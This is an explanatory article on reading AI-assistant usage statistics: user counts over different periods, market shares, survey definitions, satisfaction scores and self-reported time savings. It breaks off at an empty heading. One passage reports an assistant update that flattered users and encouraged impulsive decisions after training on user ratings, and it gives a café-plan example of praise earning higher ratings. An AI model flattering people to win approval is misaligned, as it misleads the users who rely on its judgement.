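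Buying under this kind of pressure can still be sensible. If an assistant protects a student's class rank, it is valuable to that student. But if every student gains the same advantage, nobody's rank changes, and the class benefits only if students also learn more or save time. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies may likewise invest in AI for fear of falling behind, though they did not test this. If they are right, companies pay for some seats for that reason.

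### Habitual and dependent use

Some people use assistants habitually. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that dependent users turned to chatbots often and for almost any purpose, whether or not a chatbot suited it, and became distressed when they could not use one. But one dependent participant described using chatbots to save time and make life easier, so a person can depend on chatbots and still benefit from them. The study does not show how much of a company's total use comes from dependent people.

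Using an assistant can also make it harder to do without one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had got direct solutions from an AI were more likely to give up on later tasks without it, and did worse on them. People who had used it to understand the tasks persisted more. Participants chose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may reflect existing differences between them. But if relying on an assistant weakens a skill, the user will need the assistant more next year and might demand more money to give it up, even if the assistant has not improved.

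Other evidence suggests that chatbot habits can be weak. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to spend time each day for 21 days with either a companion chatbot, which is designed for conversation and company, or word games. Four weeks after the assignment ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had carried on, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). The study was small, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may become more attached to it than people who are assigned one. Still, the result suggests that three weeks of daily conversation doesn't create a lasting habit in most people.

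Developers know that time spent can mislead. In August 2025 OpenAI said it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than whether they had done what they came to do. It also said it looked at whether people returned each day, week or month, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. But people can also return daily out of habit, and OpenAI's advertising revenue now gives it a reason to want their attention.

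### Habits also form around useful things

People form habits because repeating what worked before saves them from deciding each time. Someone who checks every contract with an assistant may do it without thinking and still catch an expensive mistake each month. Students interviewed for *Generative AI Usage of University Students* (2026) said that good experiences led them to use AI more and poor ones less, which is how a habit would form around something useful. Allcott and colleagues note that habit formation can reflect learning that benefits the user. People who never switch assistants may be satisfied with the one they have.

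This is a good reason not to dismiss repeated use. But the same daily count could come from satisfied users or from people who want to cut down, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

A forced break is one of the most useful ways to separate habit from benefit. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, interrupting a session gives someone who was only following an impulse a chance to leave, while someone who is still interested carries on. At a moreishness of 0.8 in the first table, four of every six items were unwanted, so a break at a random point would usually reach a person who would rather stop. For each type of use, OpenAI could publish the share of people who end their ChatGPT session after a break reminder. If most people stopped during casual chat and few did while writing code, the hours spent on code would be better evidence of benefit than the hours spent chatting.

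A break of several weeks tests habit more thoroughly, because it gives people time to find other ways of doing things. Suppose a university pays 200 students who use an assistant every day to go without it for a month, and 150 of them then return to it. Habit probably explains much of the earlier use by the 50 who don't return. The 150 who do are more likely to be benefiting, especially if they tried a rival during the break. But some may have returned because they find the assistant hard to resist, just as most of the lost social media use came back after the payments ended.

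Other tests can separate the causes that a break leaves mixed together:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to benefit instead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control problems | Let people set limits on their own use for the following week | Few want limits, even when setting one is easy |
| Switching costs | Move people's history and preferences to a rival for them, then let them choose | Most stay with the original |
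| Fear of falling behind | Ask whether they would prefer that everyone in their class or team went without | Most users want everyone to keep it |

People have to choose their limits in advance, because stopping in the middle of a session is hard. As with opt-out rates, the result means little unless people know they have the option. Allcott and colleagues observe that most large platforms already have tools for limiting use, but few people use them, partly because the tools are deep in the settings menus.

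The question about the whole class or team works best when the answer will be acted on. A school could hold a secret ballot on whether a year group should do its homework without AI for a term, and promise to follow the result. If students who use an assistant every night voted to give it up together, their nightly use would be poor evidence that it was making them better off.

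## Compare figures from different products

Rankings of AI assistants often compare one company's weekly user count with another's monthly count. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Google reported that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. The 20% difference between these figures doesn't measure ChatGPT's lead, because people have about four times as long to be counted in a month as in a week.

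Readers can easily miss a difference in the period over which users are counted. Rijo noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported "one billion users" in its earnings release and specified only in its presentation that these were monthly users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gave the one billion figure without stating the period.

Reports that ChatGPT reached one billion users have counted different things. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reported that it reached one billion monthly app users in May. In July OpenAI announced one billion "active users" without naming a period, and CTV News explained that the total also covered the company's programming and workplace products. Early in September OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly users. A chart comparing ChatGPT's May figure with Gemini's October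 figure would at least use monthly users for both, but it would leave out everyone who used ChatGPT only in a browser.

Comparisons with older products are also unreliable. CTV News wrote that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billion in October 2012, so the longer time is about right. Facebook was counting monthly users, and a billion weekly users, ChatGPT's figure, is harder to reach. But far more people are online now than in 2012, which makes it easier to reach a billion users by either measure.

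### What the companies have published

The table lists company statements about five assistants. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the Meta AI figure to shareholders, and Anthropic gave the Claude figure when it announced a funding round.

| Assistant | Total | Period and date | Services included | What counts as use | Is it a default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion users | Weekly, September 2026 | OpenAI's products together | Not stated | Usually not |
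| Gemini | Over 1 billion users | Monthly, October 2026 | The Gemini app | Not stated | On many Android phones |
| Meta AI | 1 billion users | Monthly, May 2025 | Meta AI in all of Meta's apps | Not stated | Yes, in WhatsApp and other apps |
| Copilot | Over 150 million users | Monthly, October 2025 | All of Microsoft's Copilots | Not stated | In Windows and Microsoft 365 |
| Claude | Over 300,000 business customers | September 2025 | Anthropic's business products | Being a customer | Usually not |

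Some of these differences matter much more than others. OpenAI's total covers several products, but ChatGPT Work and Codex together had about 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Even if none of those people also used ChatGPT, they would make up only about 3% of the 1.2 billion.

Dates matter because user numbers can change quickly. According to court documents reported by 9to5Google (2025), Gemini had 90 million monthly users in October 2024 and 350 million in March 2025. The number almost quadrupled in those five months and had almost tripled again by October 2026. Meta AI's billion is 17 months older than Gemini's, so these two figures don't show which assistant had more users in late 2026.

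Claude's figure counts organisations, so it cannot go in a ranking of users. CTV News described Anthropic as focusing on business clients, who bring in more revenue per user, so a ranking by users would also be a poor guide to how well the company was doing.

Rankings can reverse depending on which services are compared. In October 2025, Google reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app, and Microsoft reported 150 million for its Copilots and 900 million for AI features in all its products. The Gemini app leads the Copilots by more than four to one but trails Microsoft's AI features as a whole. Google is ahead again if AI features in its other products are counted, because AI Overviews alone had more than 2 billion monthly users that July. Google's lead over the Copilots is the most reliable of these results, because the Copilot figure covers a wider range of products than the Gemini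 figure and is still much smaller.

### The ratio of daily to monthly users

Two products with the same number of monthly users can differ widely in how often people use them. Analysts compare them by dividing average daily active users by monthly active users. If a product has one billion monthly users, a ratio of 10% means that 100 million people use it on an average day, and a ratio of 50% means 500 million.

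Multiplying the ratio by 30 gives the number of days a month that the average user is active, so 10% means three days and 50% means 15. This works because the daily counts for a 30-day month add up to the total days of use, and dividing that total by the number of monthly users gives the days per person.

The ratio can reverse a ranking:

| | Monthly users | Ratio | Daily users | Days per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
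| Assistant A | 1 billion | 10% | 100 million | 3 |
| Assistant B | 400 million | 50% | 200 million | 15 |

Assistant A could truthfully advertise two and a half times as many users as Assistant B, even though B has twice as many users as A on any given day.

An average of three days of use a month can describe very different groups of people. If a product has a billion monthly users, all of them might use it on three days, or about 70 million (7%) might use it every day and the other 930 million only once.

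A good product can have a low ratio if the job it does comes up rarely. A tax-return assistant may save each user hundreds of dollars but be used on only two evenings a year. Working patterns also limit the ratio. An office assistant that staff use on all 21 working days of a 30-day month reaches only 70%. Fast growth lowers the ratio too, because someone who signs up on the 21st can be active on at most ten days that month. The ratio is most useful for comparing products that do similar jobs and are growing at similar rates.

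Google gave no daily figure for Gemini with its October results. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* said the company's daily and weekly user numbers both "continue to produce all-time highs", which shows that the numbers have risen but not how large they are.

### What the totals can settle

Readers can still work out limits on the missing figures. Everyone who uses a product in a given week has also used it that month, so ChatGPT's monthly total must be at least as large as its weekly one, and Gemini's weekly total can't exceed its monthly one. Gemini's weekly total also can't average much below 230 million, because each monthly user must be active in at least one of the month's 4.3 weeks. The same reasoning gives limits for an average day.

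| Users | ChatGPT | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| In a month | At least 1.2 billion | About 1 billion (published) |
| In a week | 1.2 billion (published) | 230 million to 1 billion |
| On an average day | 170 million to 1.2 billion | 33 million to 1 billion |

ChatGPT therefore had more weekly and monthly users than Gemini in the autumn of 2026, assuming the companies define an active user in roughly the same way. If OpenAI counted people with two accounts twice and Google did not, ChatGPT's lead would be smaller. But the 20% gap compares ChatGPT's weekly users with Gemini's monthly users. ChatGPT's monthly total is probably well above its weekly one, so the real monthly gap is probably larger.

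The daily ranges overlap, so the totals do not show which assistant more people use on an average day, though ChatGPT is more likely to be ahead. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users were active each day, Gemini would need more than 600 million daily users to overtake it, and Gemini's average user would have to open it on 18 days a month.

### Paying customers

Counts of paying customers avoid the problem of different time periods, but they can still cover different services. Kowalski (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that OpenAI's count of 100 million in December 2026 included businesses, while the 50 million it reported in February did not.

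According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI also reported more than 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them to the 50 million consumers gives about 59 million, so the increase over nine months was nearer 70% than 100%, which is still very fast. The figures may still count different things, since Kowalski wrote of paid plans and Faisal of paying subscribers. A firm that buys ChatGPT for 500 workers might count as one plan or as 500 subscribers.

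Google has no equivalent figure for consumers. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gave a total of 325 million paid subscriptions across all its consumer services, including YouTube Premium, which people buy to watch videos without ads. A reader therefore can't learn anything about demand for AI by comparing that total with ChatGPT's 100 million.

Figures for business products are easier to compare. In early 2026, Google said it had sold more than 8 million seats of Gemini Enterprise, OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users, and Microsoft had 15 million seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. These figures were at most a few weeks apart, and all three count individual workers whose employers pay. Microsoft was clearly ahead. Google and OpenAI were too close to rank because both figures are minimums, so the actual totals could be equal. Google's product was only four months old, so it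 was selling seats quickly.

### How outsiders estimate use

Research firms try to fill the gaps in what companies publish. Some recruit people who let software record which websites they visit or which phone apps they open, then scale up the results to the whole population. Others count payments to each seller in card or expense records with people's names removed.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
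|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | Visits to an assistant's website | Phone apps and assistants inside other software |
| App panel | Downloads or use of phone apps | Use in a browser, including most use on office computers |
| Card spending | Payments to the seller | Free use, large firms that pay by invoice, and AI sold as part of a package |
| Prompt panel | Requests that panel members send | Use on devices the panel software cannot record, such as many work computers |

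These gaps affect some products more than others. Suppose two assistants have 100 users each, so each has 50% of the market. The first has 70 users on its website and 30 on its phone app, and the second has 20 on its website and 80 on its app. A firm that measures web traffic would put the first assistant's share at 78% (70 of 90), while a firm that measures app use would put it at 27% (30 of 110). Card records would badly undercount Copilot, since large employers usually pay Microsoft by invoice.

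Panels are also unreliable for small products. If 10,000 people stand for 250 million adults, each represents 25,000. An assistant that 30 panel members use would have an estimated 750,000 users, but chance alone could easily make that number anything from about 480,000 to a million. Readers need to know the panel's size to work out this margin. Rijo noted that Comscore, which estimates Americans' use of seven assistants, did not disclose panel sizes or margins of error for its 2026 figures.

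An outside estimate still has one big advantage over company totals, because one firm applies the same method to every product. Even if the firm's panel has too many students, a large change from one month to the next may be real, as long as the panel has not changed.

### When ChatGPT's share fell below half

The date when ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% depends on the measure. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported the drop in June 2026. Fortune (2026) had already reported in February that ChatGPT's share of the app market had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3%, while Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%. Those estimates came from Apptopia, a firm that tracks phone apps. Comscore measured the share of prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants, and found that ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January to 50% in June 2026, while Gemini's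 rose from 17% to 30%.

"For the first time" therefore cannot be true of Apptopia's measure, and Comscore did not release its own until September. Hale's headline doesn't name the market, so the 50% cannot be compared with either estimate. But all of these reports show ChatGPT losing share, and the two with figures for Gemini show it gaining.

A product's share can fall without its use falling. ChatGPT's share of prompts in Comscore's data fell from 70% to 50%, but its number of prompts would have stayed the same if the total had grown by 40%, and risen if the total had grown faster. OpenAI's weekly users worldwide increased from 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in September, so the product was growing while its share fell.

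A product's share of users can even fall when nobody uses it less. Suppose 80 of 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 use Gemini, with some using both. Counting people who use both twice, there are 130 users, and ChatGPT has 62% of them. If 30 more ChatGPT users start using Gemini too, ChatGPT's share drops to 50% (80 of 160), even though it still has all 80 users. This matters because Zou's survey of American users found that trying a second assistant is common. The percentage of people who use a product is much easier to interpret than its share of all users, and for ChatGPT it would have stayed at 80%.

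A product's share also depends on which rivals are counted. An assistant with 50 of every 100 prompts has half the market, but if a researcher adds another product with 25 prompts, the assistant's share falls to 40%. A reader should check that the list of products stayed the same before concluding that a change in share reflects a change in use.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Surveys avoid the companies' definitions by asking people directly, but each survey has its own definition. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. The same month, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology firms, reported that 75% of adults had used generative AI and 30% used it every day (Wham, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in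 Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI.

| Survey | Whom it describes | What they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Adults | Have ever used generative AI | 75% |
| Gallup | Employees | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| CCIA | Workers | Use AI on the job | 47% |
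| CCIA | Adults | Use generative AI every day | 30% |
| Census Bureau | Businesses | Use AI | About 25% |
| Gallup | Employees | Use AI at work daily | 16% |

All of these figures can be true at once. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a poem in 2023 and never went back is included in the 75%. A nurse who uses an assistant every evening to plan meals, but never at work, counts as a daily user in the CCIA's figure but not as a user in Gallup's.

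The CCIA's headline figure of 75% is higher than Gallup's 53% mainly because it counts people who have ever used AI. When the two surveys ask nearly the same question, the CCIA's figure is 47% of workers, which is lower than Gallup's 53%. The CCIA is a trade association with an interest in showing that AI is popular, but that interest does not explain the gap between the 75% and 53% figures.

The Census Bureau's figure differs because it counts businesses. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 workers each and a hospital with 910. If the hospital is the only employer that uses AI, and 50 of its staff use it, then 10% of employers use AI, 91% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 5% of workers use it themselves. Large firms adopt many technologies sooner than small ones, so a count of businesses will often look low beside a count of workers. Staff may also use their own accounts without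 telling anyone, and a survey of workers can pick up this use when a survey of businesses misses it.

A small change in a survey question can greatly change the result. The Census Bureau first asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and later asked about use in any business function. A bakery that uses AI only to write job advertisements would answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. If 10% of businesses use AI in production and another 7% use it only for tasks such as advertising or bookkeeping, the new wording raises the result from 10% to 17%. A chart that joins the two series without marking the change would show a sudden jump in AI use, even if no business had done anything different.

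### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Decide what the comparison is for. Monthly users are a reasonable measure of reach, daily users of routine use, and paying customers of demand.
2. Check that both figures count the same thing, whether people, seats, businesses or prompts. If they don't, and nothing published converts one into the other, stop.
3. Find the date, country and period of each figure. Where the periods differ, work out the highest and lowest values that each product could have, as with ChatGPT and Gemini above.
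4. List the services in each total. If one total covers more than the other, see whether the narrower one is still larger.
5. Find out whether people chose each product, had to use it or found it already installed.
6. Look for an outside estimate that covers both products by the same method, and ask which of them its gaps would favour.
7. Rank the products only if the order survives all of these checks.

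Gemini and the Copilots pass this test for October 2025 if the question is about reach. Both companies counted monthly users in the same month, the broader total was the smaller one, and a gap of 500 million is too wide for ordinary differences in definition to explain. The comparison is less helpful to an employer choosing between them for office work, because neither total shows how many people use the assistant for that.

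The user figures for Gemini and Meta AI are not comparable. Google and Meta each reported about a billion monthly users, but they did so 17 months apart, and neither said what a person had to do to be counted. Meta's total also included people who used the assistant inside apps they had opened to message friends. An outside panel could compare the two assistants if it recorded deliberate requests to each in the same month, including requests made inside WhatsApp. Without such a panel, a chart that shows both assistants should not rank them.

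## Read satisfaction and time-saved figures

Companies and employers also publish survey figures on how satisfied people are with an AI assistant and how much time it saves them. These should be better evidence than a count of users because they come from asking people whether they benefit, but the surveys often miss people who gave up on the product. Even honest users can also be badly wrong about how long their work would have taken without it.

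### How satisfaction can rise when people leave

Suppose an assistant has 120 users. In a survey, satisfied users give it 8 out of 10, neutral users give it 5 and dissatisfied users give it 2. Before the next survey, 20 of the dissatisfied users stop using it, and no one else's opinion changes.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60 | 60 |
| Neutral users | 30 | 30 |
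| Dissatisfied users | 30 | 10 |
| Average score | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| Net satisfaction | 25 | 50 |

Net satisfaction is the percentage of satisfied users minus the percentage of dissatisfied users. It has doubled, although the assistant has lost a sixth of its users and nobody is more satisfied with it than before. If the second survey had included the 20 people who left, both scores would have stayed the same.

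In July 2026 Microsoft told investors that Copilot's user satisfaction scores had "doubled" over three quarters and were at an all-time high. It did not give the score, the scale or the number of people who answered, or say whether it had asked anyone who no longer used Copilot.

A score with a fixed maximum can double only if it starts at half the maximum or less. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial in the UK civil service, found an average satisfaction score of 7.7 out of 10 in late 2024, which could not double. Either Microsoft's users were much less happy in the autumn of 2025 than those civil servants had been, or Microsoft used a different kind of score, such as a net score, which could double from 5 to 10 or from 40 to 80.

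Copilot may well have improved, since Microsoft said it had cut the product's response delay by 25% in the latest quarter. Paid seats were also growing fast, so users leaving is unlikely to explain the whole rise in the average score. But new users can change the average too. Microsoft could rule out both effects by publishing the change in score among people who had Copilot at the start, including any who have since stopped using it.

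### Surveys that include former users

The polling company YouGov measures satisfaction among former users of AI products as well as current ones. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reported UK net satisfaction scores of 56.2 for Claude, 46.5 for Gemini, 46.0 for ChatGPT and 37.2 for Copilot. The data came from BrandIndex, YouGov's regular survey about brands, and covered March to July. Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*, which covered the American results, described the question as whether people who had used a tool were happy they did.

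Including former users makes a big difference to satisfaction scores. Grok, xAI's assistant, scored 57.7 among current users and −4.7 among former users, a gap of 62.4 points. ChatGPT's gap was 63.7 points. Grok's score among current users was higher than Claude's score among current and former users combined, yet Grok was near the bottom of the combined ranking.

A combined score also depends on what share of a product's respondents are former users. Suppose two assistants each score 60 among current users and 0 among former ones. If former users make up 10% of respondents for the first and 30% for the second, the combined scores will be 54 and 42. This favours a fast-growing product, because few of its users have had time to leave. It doesn't fully explain Claude's lead, since Claude had the highest score among former users and the second highest among current ones.

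Claude's users may also be easier to please because they went looking for it, whereas many people who rate Siri or Copilot found it already on their device. When YouGov asked people in the UK which assistant they most preferred to use, 30.0% of AI users chose ChatGPT and 4.3% chose Claude. Sellers (2026), in *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*, treated this as a gap between fame and satisfaction, but people can't prefer an assistant they have never tried. The survey is good evidence that people who try Claude tend to like it, but not that the average ChatGPT user would be happier with it.

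TechRadar gave no sample size, so the half-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT is best treated as a tie. Their order was reversed in the United States, where ChatGPT scored 53.5 and Gemini 51.3. Claude came first there too, at 59.3.

Another American survey had a different winner. *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (McIntyre, 2026) reported scores out of 100 from the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which had 2,711 respondents. Gemini scored 76, Copilot 74, Claude and ChatGPT 73 each, and Grok 71. If 500 people rated each product and individual scores typically varied by 20 points, chance could produce a gap of about 2.5 points between two equally good products. The survey therefore gives little reason to rank Copilot above Claude.

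In the same survey, paying subscribers gave Gemini 82 and ChatGPT 80, according to Business Wire. The paid versions may be better, but disappointed subscribers also tend to cancel, which removes them from the paying group.

### Approval without benefit

People may be satisfied with an assistant because they have nothing to compare it with. In the civil service trial, 82% of respondents said they would not want to return to working without Copilot, but they might have said the same about a cheaper assistant. An employer choosing between two products would learn more by letting the same staff use each for a month and asking which they would keep.

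An assistant can also earn approval by telling people what they want to hear. Suppose Tom asks two assistants about his plan to open a café. One praises the plan, and he rates the answer 9 out of 10. The other points out that the rent would exceed his likely takings, and he gives it a 6. The second answer could save him thousands of pounds, but a company that relied on ratings would prefer the first.

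In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The company later said that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried it before the full release had seemed to like it.

Users are also likely to be satisfied with output when they have not noticed its mistakes. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found that staff were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of the data-analysis tasks they recorded. But when evaluators watched people do a set task in Excel, those with Copilot took 25 minutes and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it took under 21 minutes and scored 2.7. The evaluators watched only 11 people across all the tasks they set, so differences in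 skill could explain the result.

Employees may give the answer they think their employer wants. The civil service trial was part of a government effort to increase AI use, and staff who liked Copilot had a reason to report large benefits, because good results might help them keep it. Pressure at work can also discourage use. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade said they used Copilot less when their colleagues and managers were hesitant about it.

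### Forty-three minutes a day in the NHS

Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) reported that Copilot could save health service staff 43 minutes a day. More than 30,000 workers at 90 organisations took part in the trial. NHS England cited the same figure when it announced it would give Copilot to 505,000 staff.

The 43-minute saving is probably an average of the staff's own estimates. Microsoft's UK chief executive called it "a reported 43 minutes" in Government Technology's *NHS AI trial saves time and money*. It is unclear how many of the 30,000 answered or what exactly the trial asked them. By July 2026 Microsoft was telling investors that the trial "showed" the saving.

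The larger totals for the NHS come from multiplying small savings by large numbers. One such total is a potential saving of 400,000 hours a month. 30,000 people saving 43 minutes a day over 19 working days would save about that much, so it is probably the same estimate expressed as a monthly total.

Government Technology reported that Copilot could save 83,333 hours a month by taking notes in a million online meetings, which is five minutes per meeting. Such a round number looks more like an assumption than a measurement. Copilot could supposedly save another 271,000 hours by summarising long email chains. The NHS sends 10.3 million emails a month, so that is about 1.6 minutes per email. If only one email in ten needed summarising, Copilot would have to save about 16 minutes on each.

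NHS England also estimated savings of millions of pounds a month for 100,000 users. All of these calculations magnify any error in the estimate of time saved per person or per task.

### The civil service trials

The Government Digital Service based its figure of 26 minutes saved a day on a staff survey. From October to December 2024, twelve public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 staff. Near the end of that period, 7,115 of them chose a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes, which was cautious because everyone in it had claimed more. About 17% of respondents had noticed no clear saving.

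People who did not use Copilot were much less likely to answer the survey. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These percentages aren't exactly comparable, because someone could have tried Copilot in October and stopped by December. If a fifth of licence holders saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the respondents, the average saving would be about 21 minutes. If nobody outside the survey saved any time, it would be 9 minutes.

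| Trial | People with Copilot | People who answered | Reported saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | Over 30,000 | Unclear | 43 minutes |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | 7,115 | 26 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 1,716 | 19 minutes |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 | Measured by task |

The last two departments also belonged to the cross-government trial, so the results are not independent. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed a comparison group as well as Copilot users. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reported that the department's estimate of 19 minutes covered eight routine tasks. The differences between the trials' estimates matter a great deal when an employer multiplies the time saved by its number of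 staff. For the 505,000 NHS staff, 43 minutes a day comes to about 7.2 million hours over 20 working days, and 19 minutes comes to 3.2 million.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, then asked them all to keep a diary for a week. Of the 300 people whose diaries it analysed, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Most licence holders did not return a diary, so the satisfied respondents made up only about 23% of the total. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the randomly chosen staff were less likely to respond, so the survey may have missed those with no interest in Copilot.

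For each task, the diary asked how long it had taken with Copilot and how long it would have taken without. It also asked whether the person had used the result and whether they would have done the task without Copilot, and the answers to these two questions changed the figures a lot. If someone spent half an hour making a picture with Copilot that would have taken three hours by hand, they appear to have saved two and a half hours. But if they never used the picture, or would never have made one without Copilot, the department counted the half-hour as a loss.

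| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment can be too harsh, because an extra task may be worth doing. A civil servant who uses Copilot to summarise a report they would otherwise have ignored might learn something important from it. But Copilot hasn't saved them any time, and the unadjusted figure would have included a saving. Drafting with Copilot still saved more than an hour per document after both adjustments.

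The department found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either.

Even the adjusted figures depend on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without Copilot. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. If staff misjudge the effect on their speed by six percentage points, there could be no saving.

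### Believed speed and measured speed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran an experiment that directly compares what people believe with what happens. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most of those who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude models from the time.

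| | Effect of AI on time taken | For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but it had slowed them down. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

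The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they worked on each task. Their mistake was in comparing those times with how long the work would have taken without AI. A developer who has just finished a task with AI can only guess at that second figure. The civil servants had to make the same kind of guess when they estimated their daily savings.

The civil servants may not have been wrong by as much. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues stressed that their results do not show that AI is unhelpful in other kinds of work or rule out gains from later models.

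### What has changed with newer tools

The slowdown finding is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who returned from the first study, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

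These estimates are probably too low because the people who benefited most from AI often avoided the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, though METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Satisfaction surveys usually look too good because they miss people who have stopped using the product, but here the missing developers and tasks made AI look less useful. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five, and the developer submits only those other five, the experiment will show no benefit.

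METR tried to avoid this problem in its latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), by letting everyone use AI. It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task. It compared a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

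People's own estimates have risen as well. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

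Some of these answers are probably still too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 results, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Time-saved figures based on usage records still depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a programming assistant, and make that guess for each task. The estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. METR regarded them as a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Developers who say current tools make them faster are therefore probably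 right, but their estimates of how much faster remain unreliable.

### What users know that records miss

Users can reply that AI has benefits besides saving time. A developer who takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, but finishes less tired, may reasonably prefer to use it, and a record of working hours wouldn't show why. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

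The government trials found benefits of this kind. At the Department for Business and Trade, an employee with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate on every word of a meeting, because Copilot kept a record. Neurodivergent staff there were more likely than others to recommend Copilot to colleagues. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 65% of users reported higher job satisfaction, and many said Copilot reduced the mental effort of their work.

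Users know best whether they enjoyed their work, but they may misjudge how much time they saved, so an employer shouldn't use high satisfaction to estimate the hours or money saved. It also shouldn't dismiss a tool that staff find helpful just because it saves no time.

### How to ask

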